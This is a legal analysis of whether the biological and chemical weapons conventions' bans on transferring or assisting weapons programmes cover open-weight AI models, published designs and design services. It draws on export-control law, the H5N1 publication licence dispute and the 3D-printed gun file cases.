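# Treaty bans on assisting biological and chemical weapons programs, applied to open AI models, published designs and design services

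## What the two treaties forbid and whom they bind

Most of the world's states have renounced biological, toxin and chemical weapons by joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC). Both treaties also forbid their members to transfer such weapons to others or help others get them. Neither ban mentions software, data or designs, so it is an open legal question whether the bans apply to a government or company that releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model, publishes a hazardous design, or designs molecules and organisms for customers.

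The BWC has fifteen articles and has been in force since 26 March 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, the overview page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 189 States Parties, meaning states that have joined the treaty and are bound by it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons, while the BWC bans the weapons themselves. The BWC has no inspectors. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021) note in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* that it also lacks a permanent organisation and binding verification, and that a support unit of three people served the whole treaty when they wrote.

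The CWC, in force since 29 April 1997, is far longer than the biological weapons treaty and has much stronger means of verification. States declare their stocks and relevant chemical plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends inspectors to check.

An AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. People who download it can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do, and can train it further, including to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers. Users send requests and receive answers, so the provider can keep a log, refuse a request or close an account. A design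 service designs molecules, proteins or organisms for a customer, using its staff or software that it runs. The customer receives a design, such as a genetic sequence, and someone still has to make the physical product. A hosted model that designs proteins on request is also a design service.

In August 2026 the chair of a BWC working group, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, opened its session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse, according to CBW Events' daily reports from the meeting, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

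### The wording of the bans

Article III of the BWC contains two undertakings. Under the transfer ban, a State Party promises "not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly" anything listed in Article I. The word "indirectly" covers transfers through a middleman. Article I lists biological agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, but it covers agents and toxins only when their type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Under this test, which specialists call the general purpose criterion, the same bacterial culture can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and forbidden in a weapons programme.

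Under the assistance ban, a State Party also promises not to help others "in any way" to manufacture those items or acquire them by other means, and not to encourage or induce them to do so. The ban names the others as "any State, group of States or international organizations". This list of recipients is narrower than the transfer ban's "any recipient whatsoever". On the wording alone, a government that gives a pathogen to a terrorist group breaks the treaty, but one that only coaches the group may not. However, a review conference in 2006 read Article III as covering recipients at the sub-national level. Summaries tend to omit the list. UNODA's table of provisions has "anyone" in its place, and the overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, leaves out the recipient of the assistance altogether.

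A less familiar gap is that the assistance ban in Article III does not mention development. Article I forbids a State Party to "develop", produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, but the assistance ban covers only help to manufacture or acquire them. If design work falls under any of these terms, it is development, so a government could argue that Article III does not cover helping a neighbour to design a pathogen without taking any step towards making it. This argument is stronger if the design stays on a computer, but weak if manufacture is plainly the next step, because helping with the design then also helps with manufacture.

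The CWC divides the same ground into separate sub-paragraphs of Article I, which PacLII's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an online copy of the treaty, reproduces in full. Sub-paragraph (a) holds the transfer ban: no State Party may "transfer, directly or indirectly, chemical weapons to anyone". The definition of a chemical weapon has three parts, and each counts by itself:

- toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them, unless their holder intends them for permitted purposes and the types and quantities fit those purposes;
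- munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm through those chemicals;
- equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions and devices.

A drum of precursor can count as a chemical weapon in law even without a shell. Permitted purposes include research, medicine, industry, farming, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement.

Sub-paragraph (d), the assistance ban, forbids a State Party to help, encourage or induce "anyone", "in any way", to engage in an "activity prohibited to a State Party". The last phrase describes the activity and does not limit who carries it out. A private group cannot breach the CWC because it is not a party to it, but if the group makes nerve agent, it does something a State Party may not do, so a State Party may not help it. NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, takes this view in *Information About the Convention*,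 where it describes the ban as covering aid to acts of "individuals, groups, or another State". One government's web page is slight evidence of what all the parties meant, but this reading agrees with the plain words of the treaty.

The range of activities is also wide, covering development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, retention, transfer, use and military preparations for use. Because assistance is itself a prohibited activity, the wording even covers helping someone else to provide assistance.

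| | BWC, Article III | CWC, Article I(1)(a) and (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not receive the items | "any recipient whatsoever" | "anyone" |
| Whom a State Party may not help | "any State, group of States or international organizations" | "anyone" |
| Manner of help | "in any way" | "in any way" |
| Help towards what | manufacture or other acquisition of the listed items | any activity the treaty forbids to a State Party, including development and use |

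Both transfer bans cover material things such as cultures, chemicals, shells and sprayers. "Equipment" is the least specific term, but both treaties limit it. The BWC covers equipment designed to use agents or toxins for hostile purposes, and the CWC covers equipment designed for use directly with chemical munitions. A general-purpose AI model meets neither condition on any ordinary reading. Most of the difficulty about models and designs comes from the assistance bans, which forbid assisting "in any way".

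### How lawyers read such texts

Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out the rules for interpreting treaties. The convention does not itself govern the BWC, which predates its entry into force in 1980, but international courts apply the same rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

An interpreter starts in good faith from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. BWC Article III switches halfway through from "any recipient whatsoever" to a narrower list of recipients. That is a contextual argument for a narrow reading, because the drafters had just shown that they knew how to write broadly. Purpose supports a broader reading, since the preambles of both treaties express a determination to exclude completely the use of these weapons. Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention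 on the Law of Treaties also requires the interpreter to take account of any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, and of later practice that establishes such an agreement. Article 32 then allows the interpreter to consult the negotiating record and other supplementary material, either to confirm the result or to determine the meaning when it remains ambiguous or comes out absurd.

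The later agreements matter most for new technology. According to the International Law Commission (2018), the UN body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, such an agreement requires a common understanding that the parties are aware of and accept, but it does not have to be legally binding. If some parties take a conflicting position, there is no agreement to the extent of the conflict and for as long as it lasts. Silence may count as acceptance, but only when the circumstances call for some reaction.

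The Commission found that states and courts give the parties wide latitude to interpret their own treaty, sometimes beyond the ordinary meaning of its terms, but are reluctant to accept that practice alone can amend it. At the Vienna conference, states voted 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to delete a draft article that would have allowed modification by practice. An agreed reading that "in any way" covers the release of a model would fit within the parties' latitude, but adding software to the list of forbidden items would look much more like an amendment.

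Draft conclusions from 2013, in a United Nations document, exclude the conduct of companies and other non-state actors from "subsequent practice", although it may help in assessing what the states have done. Any number of companies could therefore release open-weight models without changing the meaning of either treaty, but their governments' reasons for allowing or stopping them might change it.

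### Review conferences, the OPCW and the missing court

BWC States Parties record their shared interpretations of the treaty at review conferences, held roughly every five years since 1980. The final declarations contain what diplomats call "additional understandings and agreements". Revill and colleagues explain that this label covers both statements that interpret or define a provision and guidelines or recommendations on how to carry it out. Only the interpretive statements fix what the treaty means.

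The 2006 declaration, reprinted in the BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011), contains both interpretations of the treaty and recommendations for implementing it. Article I of the BWC does not explicitly forbid "use", but the 2006 conference reaffirmed that using agents for other than peaceful purposes "is effectively a violation of Article I". This is a bold interpretation, which NTI traces to 1996. The declaration's call for effective export controls under Article III is a recommendation. The conference also reaffirmed that Article I covers artificially created agents and applies to developments in all relevant fields of science. The BWC therefore plainly covers a virus that someone designs with AI and then makes for hostile ends. The 2006 text does not settle whether the model that designed it is a form of forbidden help.

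A review conference's consensus declaration can carry legal weight. Under the International Law Commission's 2014 draft of *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*, a decision of such a conference counts as a later agreement to the extent that it expresses "agreement in substance between the parties", whatever the form or procedure. The weight of any agreement depends on how clear and specific it is. However, delegates have sometimes set aside suspected or admitted violations to reach consensus. In 1980 they put off their concerns about a suspicious anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk until they had agreed the declaration, and in 1996 they left Iraq's admitted violations out of the final document. The 2001 conference broke down, resumed a year later and produced no article-by-article review. The declarations are therefore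 poor evidence of who has broken the treaty, though they are decent evidence of what the parties think it means.

The Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, is the most natural place for states to agree on how the treaty applies to AI, but the preparations give little reason to expect that they will. A meeting of States Parties on 14–16 December 2026 is to set the conference's dates. The working group that reports to the conference has seven topics, including science and technology, verification and national implementation, but not Article III. The group decides by consensus, Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and controls on transfers remain one of its hardest subjects. According to CBW Events, no state has to stand by the paragraphs delegates have already agreed if the report as a whole fails. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the chair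 has warned that some measures may have to wait for the Eleventh Review Conference, in 2032, if the group does not reach agreement.

The CWC has more formal institutions than the BWC. Its parties meet every year in the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, and a smaller Executive Council deals with concerns about compliance. When consensus fails, the Conference can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote, which makes decisions easier to reach but also easier to dispute as interpretations of the treaty. In 2021 it voted to adopt an understanding that the treaty does not allow chemicals that act on the central nervous system to be sprayed for law enforcement. Under the Commission's test, a reading that some parties voted against is not an agreement of the parties, though it is still evidence of what most of them think. The views of the OPCW's secretariat and scientific advisers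 can also help in interpreting the treaty, but they are expert opinion, not an agreement between states.

No international court has ruled on either assistance ban, largely because neither treaty gives a state the right to take another to court. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Article XIV of the CWC lets states refer a dispute to the Court by mutual consent, and lets the OPCW's Conference or Executive Council request an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. The BWC has no court clause, but States Parties may consult each other under Article V or complain under Article VI to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Russia made the first Article VI complaint in October 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Security Council rejected its proposal for an inquiry.

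An older dispute involved the transfer ban more directly. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins to its allies in Southeast Asia for use in Laos and Cambodia. The UN Secretary-General sent two groups of experts, who reached no firm conclusion, and the accusation never led to a legal ruling on what "transfer" covers.

### When a release is the act of a state

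Both bans begin with "Each State Party". A private developer that posts a model is not a party to either treaty, so its act breaches the transfer or assistance ban only if the law treats that act as the state's own. Lawyers call this attribution, and its rules are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The document is not a treaty, but courts rely heavily on it. A state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution alone does not prove a breach, since a ministry may publish a model lawfully.

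The simplest case is a state organ (Article 4). If a government laboratory posts the weights of a model it trained, the state has posted them. Under Article 7, what an official does in an official capacity still counts as an act of the state even if the official exceeds their authority or ignores instructions. A laboratory director who releases a model against orders has probably acted in that capacity, but an employee who steals the file and leaks it from home probably has not.

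Article 5 covers private bodies that exercise public powers under national law. If a statute empowers a private biosecurity institute to license the publication of hazardous sequences, the state is responsible for the licences the institute grants, because the institute is using the state's power. Article 5 does not cover consulting work that the institute sells on its own behalf.

Under Article 8 a state also answers for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It would clearly be responsible if its defence ministry ordered a contractor to put a toxin-design model online. Public funding alone is not enough. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not attribute their conduct in general to the United States because it lacked proof of effective control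 over their operations. By that standard, a research grant or a state shareholding does not make a company's release attributable to the government. The government is still responsible for its own support, such as a ministry giving a developer pathogen data or time on a public supercomputer. Whether that support is forbidden assistance depends on the ministry's conduct, regardless of who later releases the model.

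The last route is adoption after the fact (Article 11). If a government takes over a private group's release, announces it as national policy and keeps the files available in its own name, the release may become an act of the state. Praise alone is not enough. The usual precedent is the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, where the International Court of Justice held that the occupation became an act of Iran once Iran's leaders had endorsed it and decided to continue it.

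Most open-weight releases by private companies would meet none of these tests. Article IV of the BWC and Article VII of the CWC still separately require the companies' governments to prevent private actors from doing what the treaties forbid. States carry out these duties largely through criminal statutes and other national law.

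## Whether making something available to everyone is a transfer

When a government laboratory posts a file, the release is the state's own act, so the transfer ban becomes relevant. The state breaches the ban only if it transfers an item on the treaty's list. Models and designs are probably not on that list. It is less clear whether an upload can be a transfer, a question that has come up in export law for years.

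### What a state has to hand over

Both transfer bans list only physical things, so a file seems to fall outside them. A genetic sequence on a disk is not a biological agent, because it cannot infect anyone until someone builds the organism, and a synthesis route is not a toxic chemical. The 2006 declaration, as the BWC Seventh Review Conference reprinted it, extends Article I of the BWC to the "components" of agents and toxins. A strand of synthetic DNA may be such a component, but the text file that specifies the strand only describes it.

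Two features of the treaties support this reading. First, the drafters mentioned information in other articles but not in the transfer bans. BWC Article X refers to exchanging "equipment, materials and scientific and technological information", and CWC Article XI has a similar list. Second, each treaty has a separate ban on assistance, which would be largely redundant if handing over a recipe already counted as handing over the weapon.

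The opposing argument starts from the words "directly or indirectly". Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, observes that scientists increasingly obtain a virus with particular properties by sharing a technique for producing it, instead of shipping specimens, as they once had to. On this view, a state that emails a sequence to a laboratory able to build the virus has delivered the virus indirectly. But "indirectly" describes how a listed item travels and does not add to the list. The argument is stronger if the state also arranges the manufacture. If a ministry sends a sequence to a commercial DNA company, pays for the order and has the product shipped to a foreign weapons programme, a physical component reaches the programme through an intermediary. A ministry that only publishes the sequence has not arranged any delivery.

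The 2006 declaration offers some further support for a broad reading. It calls for controls on "direct and indirect transfers relevant to the Convention", and "relevant" is a looser test than being listed in Article I. It also warns States Parties against using Article III to restrict peaceful transfers of "scientific knowledge, technology, equipment and materials". The delegates evidently thought that a state can transfer knowledge, and the warning would have been pointless if nobody believed that Article III could affect such transfers. But Article III also bans assistance, and restrictions on knowledge could rest on that ban alone. The call for controls is only a recommendation, so it does not add to the list of forbidden items.

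State practice is ambiguous in the same way. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025), many states have set up export controls to meet their BWC commitments, and these controls cover technology and software as well as pathogens and equipment. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, find that the volume of controlled transfers has grown, particularly for software and technology. But export controls are precautions, and they cover many things the treaty allows. A manufacturer may need a licence to sell a fermenter to a foreign vaccine plant, though nobody regards that fermenter as a biological weapon. Putting software on a control list therefore does not show that governments consider it forbidden under Article III.

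Even if a file could count as "equipment", the BWC's term covers only equipment for the hostile *use* of agents or toxins. Software that controls a spraying device's release of an agent comes close to that description, especially if a state supplies it with the device. A model that designs toxins does not use them, even if its developer trained it only for that purpose.

### An upload with no chosen recipient

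Neither treaty defines "transfer". In ordinary speech the word suggests that something passes from one holder to another, and usually that the first holder no longer has it. An upload leaves the original with the uploader and at first reaches nobody. The CWC's rules on trade in chemicals also depend on knowing the recipient. A state must notify the OPCW thirty days before it transfers the most tightly controlled chemicals to another State Party, and some sales to states outside the treaty require a certificate that names the end user. Nobody could complete such a certificate for a public download.

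However, the bans refer to "any recipient whatsoever" and "anyone", so the recipient's identity does not matter. If a state left vials of a weaponised agent in an unlocked building with a notice inviting visitors to take one, few lawyers would hesitate to call it a transfer once a visitor did so. By the same reasoning, an upload would become a transfer at the first download, with the hosting website as a middleman. It is a poor defence that the state still has its copy, because anyone who sends a digital file still has theirs. A state accused of breaching the transfer ban would do better to argue that the file is not a listed item than that it chose no recipient.

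Under the 2006 declaration, states should authorise relevant transfers "only when the intended use is for purposes not prohibited". An official can ask a named customer about intended use, but has no way to question a website's unknown future visitors. Read literally, the standard would rule out public release of anything "relevant to the Convention", including much of published microbiology. The delegates are very unlikely to have meant that, and were more likely thinking of shipments.

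### How export law treats publication

Governments had to address this question in export law once they began to control information as well as goods. In 2002 the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinates export controls on biological and chemical items, decided to cover intangible transfers, such as emailing a production method. Its members then needed rules on when information counts as leaving a country and how to treat publicly available science.

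The European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021), which covers items with both civil and military uses, includes electronic transmission in its definition of export. The definition also covers "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people outside the EU's customs territory. Under this wording, an exporter does not have to send anything or name a recipient. A company in Paris that puts controlled technology on a server open to users in Brazil appears to have exported it. In the regulation's preamble, the EU acknowledged that such a rule could burden exporters and officials, and called for general licences or common interpretations for some transmissions, such as those to a cloud.

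The regulation's control list exempts much of this. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, identifies three exemptions: information in the public domain, basic scientific research, and software generally available to the public. Technology is in the public domain if someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It can carry a copyright notice and still qualify, but probably not a licence that forbids users to pass on the file. Basic research means work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

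The public-domain exemption refers to technology that someone *has made* available, so it plainly covers the second person to post a file but may not cover the first. The exemption matters only if the regulation controls the item. The regulation's biological entries cover listed pathogens and technology specific to them, and a general-purpose model does not become such technology merely because it can answer questions about those pathogens. Officials can also demand a licence for an unlisted item under a catch-all clause, but that clause depends on a link to a particular weapons use, which someone who posts a file for the public seldom knows about.

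US law is more lenient toward the first publisher. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use items, published technology and software are generally not subject to control. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it, as does sending a manuscript to a foreign journal with the intention that it be published there. Charatsis notes that the separate US exemption for fundamental research extends to applied work if researchers in the field would ordinarily publish the results and share them broadly. Orr, writing as a Commerce Department biologist, explains in *How not to “run afowl” of deemed export regulations* that most published fundamental research in the life sciences needs no licence. She advises researchers to check before they begin whether a project might come to include work they will not publish.

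A US scientist may therefore face more export control for withholding a result than for publishing it. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an article on the laboratory synthesis of horsepox virus, points out that even discussing unpublished findings with a foreigner can require a licence. It adds that such restrictions can create the impression that the United States is not complying with the BWC. The publication exemption does not lift the separate US limits on what Americans may do to support weapons programmes.

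In January 2025 the Commerce Department applied the same approach to AI. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion put model weights on the US control list for the first time, classing them as technology. The rule covered only the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The department reasoned that the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were to take effect, it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. This did not change the treatment of published weights, because the framework had not covered them and the general exemption for published technology and software does not depend on it.

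### The H5N1 licence

The Dutch government tested the gap in the EU exemption in 2012. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. He announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the team prepared a paper for *Science*, a journal based in the United States. In December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against publishing the full methods. A World Health Organization meeting recommended full publication in February 2012, and in March the US board voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing a revised manuscript.

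The Dutch authorities then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to submit the paper. The EU's control list named highly pathogenic H5N1 and covered the technology for producing it. Officials saw a licence as "the only instrument available", according to *Gain-of-Function Debate*, van der Bruggen's 2015 presentation to a BWC meeting. Fouchier at first refused. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," he said, according to *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, a news story from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Exporting without a licence carried a maximum penalty of six years in prison or a €78,000 fine.

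He applied for the licence under protest on 24 April 2012 and received it three days later. The responsible Dutch minister told parliament in a letter, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), that he had taken the US board's favourable advice into account. *Science* published the paper in June. *Nature* had already published a similar study led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, which the US government had handled through its advisory board without export controls.

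Fouchier's employer went to court to establish that he had never needed a licence. It argued that his team wanted to understand how flu viruses become transmissible, which was basic research, and that other scientists had already published the methods. The government replied that the individual experiments had practical objectives and that using known methods does not make a new result public. On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem agreed with the government. It held that the exemptions should be read narrowly because the regulation was meant to prevent proliferation. It found that making H5N1 airborne was a practical goal and that the team's choices had produced something new, as *Science*'s willingness to publish it also suggested. The court accepted that licensing could delay science, but gave more weight to security. It also held that researchers cannot decide for themselves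 whether their work is basic research.

In mid-2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled that judgment without deciding whether the research was basic, so the legal question remains open. Fouchier had obtained an unconditional licence, so a ruling could not put him in a better position, and an interest in future cases was not enough to bring a claim. The court held that the government should not have considered the objection and that the district court should not have heard the case. In an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Koos van der Bruggen said the common opinion was that researchers still needed a licence. Anyone who objected would have to go to court before applying for one.

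Even the 2013 ruling did not establish that publishing something to the world is an export. The government had required a licence to send a manuscript to a particular journal in the United States. According to Charatsis, it treated the author as the exporter, because he could withdraw the paper until it appeared, and treated publication as the declared end use. No one could have listed the eventual readers. Van der Bruggen thought that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, although it might spread around the world within minutes. As far as he knew, neither court had addressed this. The European Society for Virology (2015) also complained that the position of European journals was unclear. According to Charatsis, it had estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens.

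Some scientists objected to licensing a manuscript at all. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) that export licences were meant for tangible things that appear clearly on a list. This was a weak criticism of EU law, because the EU list expressly included technology. The argument is much stronger when applied to the BWC and the CWC, because their lists do not include technology.

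### Gun files posted online

US litigation over gun designs dealt more directly with an upload that had no chosen recipient. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files for 3D-printing a pistol. The department reasoned that posting the files where foreigners could download them might be an unlicensed export of technical data under its rules for military items, which are separate from the Commerce Department's rules.

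The company sued in 2015, relying mainly on the constitutional right to free speech. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the rules while the case continued, without deciding the free speech question. The majority reasoned that a delay would harm the company only temporarily, whereas files released by mistake would stay online indefinitely. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow the files. A group of states then sued, and in 2019 a federal judge in Seattle set the change aside because the State Department had not justified it properly.

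In 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms to the Commerce Department's list, where publishing the files would normally have exempted them from control. It therefore made an exception for files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a firearm, or its frame or receiver. Those files stay controlled even after they are posted online. Another appeals court allowed this arrangement in 2021 because it held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision.

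These disputes show that a government can treat a public upload as an export and can withdraw a publication exemption for one kind of file. The 2020 exception depends on how much work remains for the user, since a textbook description of the same gun would fall outside it. A government could draw a similar line between a paper about a pathogen and a file ready to load into a DNA synthesiser, but that would be a national policy choice and would not add an item to Article III.

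### Why national rules do not settle the treaty question

The Netherlands and the United States are both parties to the BWC, but the Netherlands required an export licence for the Rotterdam paper, while the United States required none for a very similar paper from Wisconsin. These national rules can't show what Article III means, because it places the same obligation on both states. They also serve purposes that have little to do with the treaty, such as protecting free speech and keeping the number of licence applications manageable. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot rely on its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty, so the US publication exemption would be no defence if the BWC did forbid a release.

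Export practice falls well short of showing a common understanding among the parties, which could have helped to interpret the BWC. The Australia Group has only about forty members, and some other parties object to its controls altogether. A licensing requirement also does not imply that the activity is forbidden. The Netherlands granted Fouchier's licence under a regulation that, as Enemark notes, required governments to consider their treaty obligations. The Dutch government could not properly have granted it if it had thought that sending the paper to *Science* breached Article III. The licence is therefore modest evidence that at least one party did not regard that publication as a forbidden transfer, even though it wanted to review the paper first.

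### The duty to exchange science for peaceful purposes

The treaties also contain promises that favour openness. Under Article X of the BWC, States Parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, and have a right to take part in it. They must also carry out the treaty in a way that avoids hampering one another's economic or technological development. Article XI of the CWC makes similar promises about chemistry. It also bars States Parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the treaty and that impede peaceful trade or the spread of scientific knowledge.

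The origins of Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention help to explain why states still argue about it. According to *BWC Article X* (2025), a study based on interviews with delegations and other experts, the Soviet Union's allies introduced the text in 1971, modelling it largely on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, then added a duty to cooperate in developing and applying biology. The provision gave countries that had never wanted biological weapons another reason to join the convention.

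Export controls were one of the most divisive subjects when states negotiated a verification protocol to the BWC in the 1990s. Most agreed that controls could help prevent proliferation, but some regarded the Australia Group's controls as discriminatory against developing countries. China and others called for an end to all restrictions on transfers between States Parties. Some delegations wanted a procedure for judging export refusals, which raised the question of whether Article III is a matter for each state or for the parties together. The disagreement continued after the protocol failed in 2001. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela maintain that sanctions and embargoes, especially American ones, violate Article X. The United States and the United Kingdom reply that they do not limit legitimate transfers.

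The CWC has a similar dispute. In 1992, as negotiations on that treaty ended, Australia Group members pledged to review their chemical controls, aiming to remove them for States Parties that fully complied with the treaty. The members have kept common controls, and critics still cite Article XI against those controls.

To accommodate both sides, the 2006 declaration paired its call for export controls with a warning against restricting peaceful transfers. Under Article X, it repeated the warning but also urged states to ensure that "the promulgation of science and technology" was consistent with the treaty's peaceful purpose. Western governments can therefore cite the declaration to support licensing, and non-aligned governments to oppose excessive licensing.

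These provisions would give an open release only limited protection. They give rights to states, so a developer whose government blocked a release could not invoke them directly at the international level. Another State Party could complain that the government was withholding peaceful technology. But a duty to "facilitate" the "fullest possible" exchange does not require states to publish every result or model, and the word "possible" leaves room for security restrictions.

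The harder problem is deciding whose purpose counts. An exporting state can send a shipment to a vaccine institute and refuse a suspected weapons laboratory, but a public download reaches both. If the publisher's purpose counts, Article X favours nearly every scientific release. If each recipient's purpose counts, it favours only the part of the release that reaches peaceful users, and no one can separate that part from the rest. The 2006 text on "intended use" points towards the recipient, although it was probably written with shipments in mind. In practice, the nature of the file is likely to matter most. A machine-ready design for a device to spread a pathogen has little claim to protection under Article X. A protein-design model with wide medical use has a good claim, which is a reason not to stretch "transfer" to cover its release.

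The provisions do not rule out release on narrower terms. Enemark proposes that a government unsure about a paper could permit its export to named scientists and then pass the findings to the diplomats of every BWC State Party. He argues that cutting the methods out of a published paper could look like a failure to share under Article X, or even arouse suspicion of a secret weapons programme. His scheme would partly address that concern, but it would work less well for model weights, because every approved recipient would hold a complete copy that it could leak, and sending the weights to 189 governments would be close to publishing them. Access to a hosted model would keep the weights in one place, but the provider's government could then cut other countries off.

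Neither CWC Article XI nor BWC Article X excuses a transfer that its treaty forbids. The main undertakings in Article XI are "subject to the provisions of this Convention", and Article X covers only peaceful purposes. Both articles are likely to affect open models politically as well as legally. Countries that cannot afford to train advanced biological models have the most to gain from free downloads, and many of them already object to export controls. An agreed reading of the BWC that treated open release as a transfer would need their consent.

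## What counts as assisting, encouraging or inducing

A state that supplies a file may breach the assistance ban even if the transfer ban does not cover the file. The assistance ban has no list of forbidden items and applies to help given "in any way". Its reach depends on what "assist", "encourage" and "induce" mean, how closely the help must be connected to a weapon, and what the helper knows. Neither the BWC nor the CWC defines the three verbs.

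Other weapons treaties offer some guidance because they use almost the same words. Casey-Maslen (2018), in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, traces the wording to the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the nuclear powers to help other states get nuclear weapons. The BWC has a similar clause, and the CWC widened it to cover help to "anyone". The 1997 landmine treaty and the 2017 nuclear ban treaty repeat the CWC's version. Most public argument about the clause concerns these two later treaties, because allies of the United States worried that joint military operations or nuclear alliances might breach them. The statements states made in that debate apply to the CWC and BWC only by analogy, because they concern other weapons and military cooperation rather than software.

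### The three verbs

The most detailed analysis is *The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities*, a briefing note by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The note is about the nuclear ban treaty, whose assistance clause is identical to the CWC's. It starts with the dictionary definition of "assist", which is to "help, aid or support" a person or an action. By that definition, a defence ministry would assist a foreign weapons programme if its engineers fixed the software that the programme uses to choose toxic compounds.

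In the dictionary sense, encouraging someone means persuading them to do something, or to keep doing it, by giving support and advice. Casey-Maslen counts efforts to persuade as encouragement whether or not they succeed. On this reading, a ministry that published a pamphlet urging an ally to build a biological arsenal would be encouraging a prohibited activity, even if the ally ignored it.

At least one court has treated a publication as encouragement. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found by fourteen votes to one that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by producing a manual on psychological operations in 1983 and distributing it to the contra rebels. Extracts from the judgment in the ICRC's *ICJ, Nicaragua v. United States* show that the Court did not think it had to decide whether the contras had committed the violations.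 The case is good authority that a text can be encouragement, although it involved general humanitarian law rather than a weapons treaty, and the manual went to a particular armed group.

The meaning of "induce" is less settled. The dictionary definition that the ICRC cites requires success in persuading someone. *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement*, from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a project that measures states' conduct against the nuclear ban treaty, requires only an offer of something in exchange. Suppose a government offers a neighbour free use of a protein-design model if the neighbour restarts an abandoned weapons programme. The offer is inducement under the Monitor's definition, but under the dictionary's only if the neighbour accepts. The difference rarely matters, because a failed offer is still an attempt to persuade and so counts as encouragement.

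### Know-how and omissions

Assistance does not have to be material. Krutzsch's 2014 commentary on the CWC, which the ICRC calls widely accepted, counts "intellectual support" and "technological-scientific know-how" as assistance, along with money, specialist staff and help in concealing a programme. The commentary does not bind states, but its reading fits the treaty's words "in any way". On this reading, a design, a set of instructions or a trained model can be assistance even though none is a chemical weapon.

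Funding can also count as assistance. During the nuclear ban negotiations, Austria said that a government loan enabling another country to develop nuclear weapons "would clearly be part of assistance", according to the campaign group Don't Bank on the Bomb, which collected such statements in *Article 1(e) of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. By the same reasoning, a state that paid for the computing time to train a weapons programme's models would be assisting that programme.

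General international law has its own rule on complicity, which also covers many forms of help. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act that would also be wrongful for the helper. Haataja argues in *Complicity in Unlawful Offensive Cyber Operations Under International Law on State Responsibility* that such help can include sharing a few lines of code, details of a software vulnerability, or malware.

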